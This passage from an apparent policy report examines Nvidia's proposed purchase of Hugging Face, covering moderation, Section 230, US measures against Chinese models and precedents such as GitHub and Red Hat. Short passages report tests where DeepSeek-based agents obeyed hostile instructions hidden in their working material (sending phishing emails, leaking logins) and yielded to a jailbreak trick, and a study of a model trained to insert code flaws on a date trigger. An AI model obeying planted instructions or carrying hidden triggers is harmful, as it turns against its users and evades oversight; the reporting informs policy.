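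Section 230, a 1996 law, protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users publish. Courts haven't settled whether it also covers pictures that a user's Space generates on Hugging Face's own machines. A victim's lawyer would argue that Hugging Face helped create the pictures.

The frontier AI proposals in Congress wouldn't clearly change this. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. None had become law by 4 December, and none appears to create separate duties for hosting sites. But it would be hard for the government to block an open-weight model without ordering the Hub to disable it. The bills could also apply to Nvidia directly if its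 own models were advanced enough.

### What Nvidia could pay for

Neither company has announced a change to the Hub's moderation policy. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve "safety" and "model evaluation" on the Hub, but he gave no budget or plan and didn't mention the content rules. ConductAtlas recorded no change to the content policy between its first capture in May 2026 and its latest on 21 October. Nvidia can't lawfully direct removals before the deal closes, so the October removal was Hugging Face's own decision.

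Money would solve some of these problems. Users created about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 6,600 a day. Having a person review each one for ten minutes would take about 400,000 hours a year, the work of some 230 full-time reviewers. Paying them $100,000 each would cost $23 million a year, about 15% of Hugging Face's revenue but less than half an hour of Nvidia's sales.

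A ten-minute check can catch a model named after an actress and full of sexual sample pictures, but judging whether a language model can write a working cyberattack requires running it on a series of tests. Those tests need accelerators, and Nvidia has plenty. If a set of hazard tests cost $100 per model, running it on the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for 99% of downloads would cost $4.4 million. This would miss the unpopular models that make up the remaining 1%.

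Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that he would be "astonished" if Nvidia didn't invest in reliability and evaluation tools, and that companies could get better ways to check where a model came from. He is probably right about tools that protect paying customers from malware. Nvidia has less commercial reason to search the Hub for pictures of schoolgirls, since the victims aren't its customers, so most of the pressure to do that would have to come from regulators and bad publicity.

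### What Nvidia would be judging

As the Hub's owner, Nvidia would decide what happens to models that compete with its own Nemotron family and to hazardous models that people run on its chips. For commercial reasons, it might want to be strict with a rival laboratory's model but lenient with an uncensored one that leads hobbyists to buy better graphics cards. At least one of the uncensored GLM-5.3 versions that Stokel-Walker lists is in NVFP4, Nvidia's compression format.

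Hugging Face has such interests too. It publishes its own models, sells computing to people who run Spaces, and had investors who develop AI. But it never had a product line that could gain billions of dollars from a moderation decision. Nvidia's conflict is closer to that of Microsoft, which owns GitHub and moderates code its competitors publish there. Governments would also have more ways to pressure Nvidia than they have with Hugging Face, including over models from particular countries.

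Nvidia is unlikely to delete a well-known rival model on a flimsy pretext, because other sites would offer it within hours and the Justice Department would look into it. Unranking is a more realistic worry, because Hugging Face's policy already lists it as a sanction. An unranked model also remains available, so Nvidia could say it had kept its promise about uploading and downloading.

The rules would also be easy to change. According to ConductAtlas, a new version of the content policy takes effect ten days after Hugging Face posts it. Nvidia could add a rule on dangerous cyber capabilities, which many safety researchers would welcome, but word it to allow its own Nemotron models and exclude a competitor's. If models without safeguards brought the Hub a lot of traffic, Nvidia could instead keep the current vague rule and enforce it only in response to press inquiries.

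Under European law, Nvidia would owe a European uploader a statement of reasons if it demoted their model as a sanction. If it changed the ranking formula for everyone, it would have to disclose the main factors but wouldn't owe each developer an explanation. American developers would mostly depend on what Nvidia chose to publish.

Nvidia could reduce the suspicion fairly easily. It could let an outside panel hear appeals, and keep a public log of every model it disables, gates or removes from the rankings, along with the rule it applied. It could also run the same hazard tests on every popular model, including its own, and set the failing score before seeing any results. If Nemotron and a rival's model both failed, anyone could check whether Nvidia had gated both.

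## Who may publish and download: Chinese models, sanctions and national security

Governments can also decide what the Hub carries, and the US government worries most about Chinese models. As of early December 2026, private American companies are still allowed to download Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, and the Hub is still allowed to host them. Officials and members of Congress have spent much of the year discussing how to change that. The Hub's owner, whoever it is, would have to carry out any new rules.

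### What the rules allow now

US export controls mostly don't apply to published weights, because they don't cover software that its maker has released to everyone. In January 2025 the Biden administration controlled the export of some closed weights but exempted models with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. A laboratory would have needed a licence to send a powerful model's secret weights to a partner in many countries, but not to post the same weights publicly on the Hub. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Strict gating could weaken the exemption for published software, which depends on unlimited distribution.

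Sanctions are tougher and bar Americans from providing most services to people in Iran, Cuba or North Korea, though Congress exempted "informational materials" such as books and films. That exemption probably covers a free download of a finished model, but it doesn't cover renting an accelerator to a customer in Tehran.

Some developers exclude whole regions themselves. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models doesn't apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, and Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama 4 models to people or companies based in the EU. A developer can use a gate to ask for a visitor's country, but without one, the developer relies on users to read and obey the licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

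China also restricts access to the Hub. Since 2023, people in mainland China have needed a VPN or a mirror, such as hf-mirror, to download its files. Chinese laboratories still publish there to reach foreign users, and many of the Hub's most popular models are Chinese.

Bans on Chinese models currently apply to governments' own systems. Texas, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, mainly because its app sends users' data to China. A downloaded model needn't contact its developer, but Congress went further in December 2025 and told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. Even within government, compliance is uneven. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according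 to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

### The advisory of 8 September

Five days after Nvidia announced the deal, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), all of which publish open-weight models.

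The accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger, closed model and trains its own model on the useful answers. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development work and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

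Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used the data for later versions, or the agencies may have combined two periods. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to build on. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but officials would need a more careful account to justify removing anyone's models.

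China had responded before the advisory appeared. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). On 27 July the Chinese commerce ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Alibaba didn't respond when Reuters asked about its distillation research in November. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor in their progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

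Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing distillation. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. That is far too little data to explain how Alibaba built Qwen. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much of the country's progress depends on it.

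The legal consequences for the Hub are small so far. A company that breaks Anthropic's terms of use breaches a contract with Anthropic to which Hugging Face isn't a party. The agencies' three immediate recommendations were for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts get, and share intelligence. None involves hosts taking down weights. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, and sanctions would affect the Hub.

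### What official tests found

The most detailed official test dates from September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model completed over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The centre also found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, the centre ran the models as software agents in a simulated environment and hid hostile instructions in the material they were working on. Agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions, for example by sending phishing emails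 or handing over a user's login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims as the American models did.

The agent test should worry honest businesses most, because an attacker could turn the model against the staff of a company that deployed it. The 94% figure matters less for criminals, who can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including American ones.

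The capability results are out of date. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says NIST has identified Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Patience (2026) reports in *No Leather Jacket Required* that the research group Epoch AI used the model to break six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, once it had built the testing software. The committees now say Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cyber capability, where American officials could point to a comfortable lead a year ago.

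### What a host would have to do

In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios reported that the US Commerce Department had examined in 2025 whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. The list requires a licence to send controlled American goods and technology to a listed company. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays the story, instead describes listing as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and people could still download versions of GLM-5.3 from the Hub this autumn.

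Treasury sanctions would be much stronger. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Americans could no longer provide services to it, and a Hub account with free storage looks very much like a service. Hugging Face would probably have to close the account, although its lawyers could argue that the weights are informational materials. It is much less clear what would happen to a Kimi derivative that a student in Brazil had uploaded.

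Sharma describes another reported plan, an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This plan would affect the Hub most directly, but how would depend on the order's wording. If hosts were liable for any harm a Chinese model caused, a cautious host would remove all Chinese models. If hosts were liable only when they ignored a specific warning, the Hub could keep most of these models and handle complaints much as it does now.

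| Measure | Status | What the Hub would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Zhipu is listed. No listings had followed the distillation claims by mid-October | Probably nothing to public weights |
| Treasury sanctions | Bessent raised the possibility in July | Probably close the company's accounts and remove its own uploads |
| Liability for hosts | Reported in July, with no order issued | Remove models, screen them or accept the risk, depending on the text |
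| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Remove nothing, but federal suppliers would need to know a model's origin |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | The same for Pentagon suppliers, with derivatives included |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November | Nothing directly |

The two bills would mainly create demand for labels. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Section 1651 names ten developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the section also covers models derived from those developers' models by further training, distillation, compression or merging.

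A small defence contractor could unknowingly break the Pentagon's rule by using a model from the Hub that someone in Ohio built from Qwen and uploaded without naming a parent model. Qwen alone has more than 150,000 known derivatives. The Hub's owner could require uploaders to name the parent model, or compare their weights with those of well-known models. Comparing weights would catch many lightly modified copies, but not a model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers.

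The disclosure plan has a similar aim. It would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, officials hope this will discourage the use of such models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb says its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models, and that it uses its few Chinese ones only through approved US providers.

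None of these proposals would require the Hub to check who is downloading, but export controls on American open models might. An article in Just Security points out that developers would then have to verify their users' identities, which would end open access in any ordinary sense. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. If the department gave a similar order about an American model before its release, the Hub would have the same difficulty checking nationalities and would probably have to keep the model off the site.

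A general ban on downloading Chinese models might not survive in court, and Sharma doubts that it would be lawful. The emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions bars the president from using it to restrict informational materials, and federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they halted President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Government lawyers could argue that weights are working software rather than information. Congress could also pass its own law, like the 2024 TikTok law that the Supreme Court upheld.

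### Whether restrictions would make anyone safer

The House committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models would be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products. They also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks within days this autumn, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

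The South Korean case shows how dangerous these models can be, but it is a poor argument for a hosting ban because a criminal could get the same file from ModelScope. An American open-weight model of equal ability would be just as useful to an attacker, so it would be better to test every capable model for hacking ability, whichever country it came from.

Hidden behaviour is a better reason to treat some models differently. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived safety training. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate trap of this kind in a Chinese model. But in November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time with ordinary prompts and 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial system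 in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of political training. A bank would want to know about such an effect even if it was accidental, but most standard tests would miss it.

The committees' other main worry is dependence, and Sharma partly agrees. She points out that the comparison with Huawei fails for the weights themselves, because a customer can keep a downloaded file for ever and run it without the vendor's help. But users need the next, better version, and Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights. A company that had built everything around Qwen could therefore stop receiving free updates. Today it could probably switch to an American model within months, but switching would get harder as it trained more staff and built more software around one family of models.

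Nvidia and 24 other companies argued for openness in an open letter on 24 July, warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems, according to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. Huang co-wrote the letter, and more than 230 other companies and organisations have since joined.

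James (2026) points out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the letter's original signatories, and that none of the 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Chipmakers, server companies and cloud operators gain when models are free, while the absent laboratories lose customers, so outsiders can learn little about the security risk from either group's position.

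The letter's best argument concerns American open models. An article in Just Security argues that governments, universities and start-ups around the world will build on open models regardless, so shutting down American ones would push them towards Chinese ones. This is a convincing objection to restricting Nemotron or Meta's models, but it is much less relevant to a rule that applies only to Chinese models. The case against such a rule is that it would raise costs for honest businesses without changing what attackers and most foreign users do.

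An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as the makers of closed models would. This middle position is easier to defend than either a ban or an exemption. For the Hub, it would mean hazard tests and origin labels for popular models, and removal only for the few that failed badly.

### What Nvidia's ownership would change

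Hugging Face is an American company, so a new owner would change little in law. An order to remove Kimi would already bind it. But Nvidia's ownership would change what the government could offer or threaten informally.

Nvidia needs export licences to sell its best chips in many countries, and the US government often changes the conditions. On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury has also discussed the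 disclosure plan for Chinese models, and its secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Treasury officials therefore influence both Nvidia's foreign sales and what happens to the most popular Chinese models on Hugging Face.

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. No official has publicly linked a chip licence to what the Hub hosts, but the 2025 deal shows that this administration will set licence conditions that have little to do with a chip's security.

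If Nvidia were waiting for a licence to sell $5 billion of chips abroad, its gross margin of 74.8% would make those sales worth about $3.7 billion in gross profit, or roughly 25 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. If an official then asked for Kimi to be made harder to find, Nvidia's managers would think of the licence even if the official didn't mention it, and removing one model from the rankings would cost the company almost nothing.

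The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce a company into suppressing other people's speech. To use that ruling, someone would have to find out about an official's request and prove that it was a threat. An open ban would bring lawsuits within days, but a request made in a private phone call might leave no evidence except a drop in Kimi's visitors.

Nvidia has become more vulnerable to such requests since November, which gives it more reason to show that it is cooperative. AsiaOne reports renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line on China, and attention to cases of smuggled Nvidia chips that had gone unpunished.

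Kimi K3 would be an especially awkward model for Nvidia to host. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, a White House official said in July that Moonshot had built it with banned Nvidia chips, which Huang disputed. As the Hub's owner, Nvidia would be distributing a model that the government had linked to illegal use of its own chips. Critics could say Nvidia was protecting a customer if it kept the model up, but removing it could look like an admission that the official's claim was true.

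But Nvidia could also resist better than Hugging Face could. It can afford years of litigation, and Huang has already warned US officials against banning Chinese open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*). He also had a commercial reason, since a ban would take away some of the best free models that people run on Nvidia's chips.

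Nvidia also wants Chinese laboratories to keep designing for its hardware. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out this spring. If the Hub expelled Chinese laboratories, they would have less reason to make their models run well on Nvidia's chips. Foreign users who followed them to ModelScope would also find more software written for Huawei's chips.

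This commercial protection may not last. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October, and is reportedly discussing deeper involvement. If Reflection's models or Nemotron became as good and as cheap as Qwen, Nvidia would lose fewer chip sales by giving up Chinese models, and might gain from it.

Nvidia would most likely lobby against a formal ban and obey one if it came. The greater risk is that it would agree to smaller government requests, such as adding a warning label or lowering a model's ranking, which an independent Hugging Face would have had less reason to accept. Huang's promise to support open models "from every model builder" wouldn't clearly prevent this. A public log of government requests would prevent it if the log covered informal requests and requests about ranking as well as removals.

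European governments also worry about depending on American companies for both chips and models. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, European customers lost them too. Downloading weights gives some protection, because the US government can't switch off a copy on a European server. But European users get most new open-weight models through Hugging Face, an American website, and if Nvidia buys it, the site's owner would also sell them the chips. According to Patience, Hélène Bringer, who runs Google's French cloud partner S3NS, conceded at a summit on the subject in Brussels in November that no one is fully sovereign.

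China could also reduce the supply of new models to the Hub, even if the US imposed no restrictions. If it adopts the export controls it is reportedly considering, Chinese laboratories might have to stop publishing their best models abroad, and a Hub owned by an American chipmaker would be an obvious first target. Models already on the Hub would remain, but their users would not get the next versions.

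## What happened when other shared developer platforms were bought

Nvidia doesn't own the Hub yet, so it has no record as the owner. But Microsoft and IBM have owned comparable businesses for years, and Nvidia has bought software and equipment that its rivals use. In most of these cases, the buyer promised openness in much the same words Huang used in September.

### Why Europe approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub

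The closest comparison is GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share source code. Microsoft agreed to buy it in June 2018 for $7.5 billion. Many open-source programmers distrusted Microsoft, and GitLab, a rival host, said the week of the announcement that people were moving projects to it at ten times the usual rate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised that GitHub would "operate independently and remain an open platform" (Engadget, 2018).

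The European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub in October 2018, five weeks after Microsoft notified it of the deal, and attached no conditions. According to the Commission's decision, *Case M.8994* (2018), GitHub had more than 28 million registered users and between 30% and 60% of its market, depending on how officials defined that market. They considered whether Microsoft could use GitHub's position to push its own programming tools and its cloud service, Azure, and decided that it had neither the ability nor the incentive to do so.

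Officials thought Microsoft lacked the ability to use GitHub to favour Azure at other clouds' expense, because programmers could leave. Git, the software underneath GitHub, gives everyone who works on a project a full copy of the code and its history. GitLab and Bitbucket offered similar hosting, and many people already used more than one site. Every customer who gave officials an opinion said their developers would switch hosts if Microsoft favoured Azure in this way.

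Microsoft argued that it had no incentive for favouritism because it was buying GitHub mainly to improve its reputation among younger programmers, and favouritism would ruin that reputation. The Commission found no plan for favouritism in Microsoft's internal documents. Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, told officials that Microsoft "would not undermine the open nature of GitHub".

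Nvidia could reuse the argument about reputation almost unchanged. The argument that users could leave applies less well to the Hub, because a typical Hub user has copies of only a few models. The Commission also dismissed the concern that Microsoft would bundle GitHub with Azure, partly because Microsoft had at most 15% of the cloud market, whereas Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is far larger.

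### What Microsoft did with GitHub

GitHub kept growing after Microsoft bought it. It counted 24 million developers in autumn 2017 and 31 million a year later, an increase of 29%. By October 2025 it counted 180 million, an average increase of about 29% a year. The purchase didn't drive users away, but growth was no faster than in the year before it closed. These figures count accounts, many of which are probably idle.

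Microsoft spent money on GitHub and made some of it cheaper. GitHub gave free users unlimited private repositories in 2019 and extended them to teams of any size in 2020. Programmers can still send code from GitHub to Amazon's or Google's cloud, so the favouritism that the European Commission investigated hasn't happened in any obvious form.

GitHub's free code editor, Atom, did worse. It was the part of GitHub that competed most directly with a Microsoft product, the editor Visual Studio Code. In 2018 GitHub's incoming chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company would keep developing both editors, but GitHub shut Atom down in December 2022. The Commission had pointed out that anyone could fork Atom, and volunteers did, but their version has remained a niche product, while about three-quarters of developers use Microsoft's. Atom was already losing ground in 2018, so it might have failed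 under any owner. Hugging Face's nearest equivalents are its Optimum libraries for AMD and Intel chips, which Nvidia could leave understaffed without announcing a decision.

The Commission also misjudged how valuable GitHub's data would become. It considered whether Microsoft might cut competitors off from bug reports and proposed code changes, but accepted that Microsoft had no concrete plans for this data and saw little value in it. Five years later, researchers used these records to build SWE-bench, which was for a time the standard test of AI programming ability.

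In June 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type. OpenAI had trained the model behind it on public code from GitHub. A year later GitHub began charging most users $10 a month for it. More than 20 million people had tried it by July 2025. Some programmers were furious because they had published their code under licences that require credit. A group sued in 2022, and a judge had dismissed most of their claims by mid-2024.

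Copilot was probably the most important thing Microsoft did with GitHub, but neither Microsoft's promises nor the merger review covered it. Nobody in 2018 had thought to ask for a promise about training AI, so Copilot didn't break one. It didn't shut out competitors either, because they could download the same public code, and several built their own assistants. Nvidia hasn't said how it would use the Hub's private records, which leaves a similar gap that people can see in advance this time.

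### Sanctions and a deleted exploit

In July 2019 GitHub cut off private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Tech Monitor described developers who suddenly lost access to months of work. According to GeekWire, Friedman wrote that US trade law required the restrictions and that public repositories were still available everywhere.

The blocks weakened the argument that users can easily leave. GitHub says on its trade controls page that it doesn't believe the law allows it to let restricted users download their private repositories. Some can regain access by making a repository public, but they can't undo that. Programmers who had their own copies lost little, but those who had relied on GitHub for storage had to choose between keeping their code private and getting it back.

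GitHub restored every service in Iran under a US licence it got in January 2021 (GitHub, *Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). More than four years later, it reopened private and paid services in Syria after the US relaxed its rules on the country.

Microsoft's ownership probably didn't cause GitHub to block developers in countries under US sanctions. GitLab's *Trade Compliance* states that users need US permission to send its software to the same countries. According to a reader's comment on *GitHub starts blocking developers in countries facing US trade sanctions* (2019), GitLab had also warned in 2018 that people there might lose access to its website when it moved to Google's cloud. An independent GitHub would have had to obey the same law, and might have had fewer lawyers to seek a licence.

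A dispute in March 2021 did involve Microsoft's own interests. Chinese state-backed hackers were breaking into organisations around the world through serious flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. A week after Microsoft released fixes, a security researcher uploaded code to GitHub that demonstrated an attack using the flaws. The code was removed within six hours. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team and describes an outcry across the industry.

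GitHub gave a reasonable defence, saying it had removed the code because criminals were actively exploiting the flaw and many Exchange servers still lacked the fix. DVHardware's *GitHub controversy after deletion of Microsoft Exchange exploit code* reports that GitHub's defenders also said it had removed similar code aimed at other companies' products. But researchers had no way to check whether GitHub would have removed code targeting a competitor's product within six hours.

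The following month, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited public comment on new rules. The final version, quoted in Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021), permits code with both defensive and criminal uses but bans using GitHub "in direct support of unlawful attacks". GitHub could probably still have removed the Exchange code under these rules. Researchers could now cite a written standard when they disagreed with a removal, but GitHub still decided how to apply it.

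Nvidia would face the same suspicion over how it moderates the Hub, even when its reasons were good. It could publish clear moderation rules before any scandal, rather than after one as GitHub did.

### The end of GitHub's independence

GitHub had its own chief executive until August 2025, when Thomas Dohmke said he would leave. Microsoft didn't replace him and moved GitHub's managers into its CoreAI division. Nadella's promise that GitHub would operate independently had lasted almost seven years, and nobody outside Microsoft could enforce it.

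A few months later, GitHub announced a charge of $0.002 a minute for automated jobs that customers ran on their own machines for private repositories. These jobs had been free because customers supplied the computing. GitHub postponed the charge almost immediately because customers objected strongly. As the Hub's owner, Nvidia could charge a similar fee to people who run models on other companies' chips, without requiring them to use its own.

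GitHub has also had reliability problems, including six incidents that degraded its services in February 2026, though heavy traffic from AI coding tools may explain these better than the reorganisation does. A few well-known projects have left, including the programming language Zig, which moved to Codeberg, a non-profit host, in late 2025. These departures barely affected GitHub's totals, and Microsoft had much less reason to fear a mass exit than the Commission's customer survey suggested.

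### IBM and Red Hat

IBM closed its $34 billion purchase of Red Hat in July 2019. Red Hat builds a version of the Linux operating system from open-source code and sells support for it. IBM promised to keep Red Hat independent and neutral between cloud companies. American and European regulators approved the deal without conditions.

Red Hat's yearly revenue was about $3.4 billion before IBM bought it and roughly doubled over the next five years. Its software still runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which compete with IBM.

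People who used Red Hat's work without paying had a harder time. Many ran CentOS, a free near-copy of Red Hat's main product that Red Hat sponsored. In December 2020 Red Hat announced that support for the latest version of CentOS would end in 2021 instead of 2029. Volunteers and companies launched two replacements, Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux, built from the source code Red Hat published. In June 2023 Red Hat stopped making the exact source code of its main product public. Customers can still get it, but Red Hat can end their subscriptions if they republish it.

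Nobody has shown that IBM ordered either change, and Red Hat had its own reasons to dislike companies that sold support for free copies of its product. Red Hat still publishes the code of CentOS Stream, which previews its next releases, so it could say that it was as committed to open source as ever, even though its rivals had lost the code they needed. The replacements survived, and Oracle, SUSE and the company behind Rocky Linux set up a shared source of compatible code within two months.

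Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, has argued that GitHub and Red Hat improved after their sales. He is mostly right about paying customers, and GitHub's free users also gained for the first few years, but he is wrong about people who relied on CentOS or Atom. It's hard to credit the buyers with all the improvement, because the software industry boomed over the same period and both companies were growing quickly before they were sold.

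For the Hub's free users, what happened to CentOS matters more than Red Hat's revenue. Hugging Face pays for the storage and downloads it gives away, and an owner can cut these back without singling out any competitor.

### Nvidia's own record

Nvidia has bought several businesses that its competitors or their customers depended on. Mellanox, whose equipment links the chips in a data centre, is the most instructive case because a regulator turned Nvidia's assurances into binding conditions.

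In April 2020, China conditionally approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, 362 days after the companies notified it. Its regulator put Nvidia's share of the world market for data-centre graphics chips at 90–95%. The main conditions, according to Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), required Nvidia to supply customers on fair terms, without forcing them to buy chips and networking equipment together, and to keep both product lines compatible with other companies' equipment. Nvidia also had to keep certain Mellanox communication software open source, store rivals' confidential information separately, and keep its chip and networking teams apart. The conditions ran for six years, and Nvidia couldn't ask to have any lifted sooner.

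These rules closely resemble what AMD might want for the Hub. Chinese officials haven't publicly accused Nvidia of breaking the rules on open-source software or rivals' secrets. Their preliminary finding of September 2025 concerned the weaker products Nvidia sold in China to comply with US export controls.

Chinese officials had anticipated this conflict. One of the 2020 conditions let customers stockpile up to a year's supply, which Akin Gump's lawyers interpreted as protection against tighter American controls.

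The timing also makes the finding hard to read as a neutral judgment. China announced it during a week of trade talks with the US (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). Nvidia replied that it complied with the law "in all respects", according to CTech, which put the possible fine at 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue. Less than two months later, the White House said China had agreed to drop its investigations of American chip companies (Trivium China, 2025, *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies*). Yet Nvidia was still listing the finding as a risk the following August. A promise that a government can enforce is stronger than one made in a blog post, but the government may enforce it for unrelated reasons.

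The business itself grew quickly. Mellanox had sales of $1.3 billion in 2019, and Nvidia's networking division sold $8.2 billion in the three months to October 2025. Competitors were worried enough that in 2023 AMD, Intel, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta and others formed a group to develop an open alternative to the technology Mellanox was best known for.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, by contrast, failed. Arm designs the basic architecture of the processors in nearly all smartphones and licenses it to companies that compete with one another. Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm in September 2020 and promised to keep licensing openly and treat customers neutrally. British officials concluded that Nvidia could hurt its rivals by restricting their access to Arm's designs, and that promises about future conduct wouldn't solve the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal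 in December 2021, partly because Arm's customers trusted it with their plans, and Nvidia gave up two months later.

Nvidia's failed bid for Arm is the best precedent for anyone who wants to stop the Hugging Face deal. In both cases Nvidia offered to buy a neutral supplier and keep it neutral. But Arm's customers would have needed years to redesign their products around another architecture, while AMD could host its own models within a week. Arm stayed independent, but within seven months of the deal's collapse it sued Qualcomm, one of its largest customers, over licences.

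Nvidia finished buying Run:ai in December 2024. Run:ai's software divides AI chips among users, and at the time it worked only with Nvidia's. The founders said they would open-source it so that it could support other chips too. In April 2025 Nvidia published the scheduler, the part that decides which job runs where, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but didn't publish the rest of the product. This only partly kept the promise, though it gave rivals access to some of the software when they previously had none.

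SchedMD, which Nvidia bought in December 2025, is the most recent case and in some ways the most similar. It develops Slurm, free software that schedules jobs on about 60% of the world's supercomputers, according to daily.dev. Nvidia promised to keep developing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software" for a wide range of hardware. Some users hope Nvidia will pay for overdue improvements, but specialists worry about its neutrality, as *Nvidia's Buy of Main Supercomputer Software Raises AI Chip Neutrality Concerns* reports.

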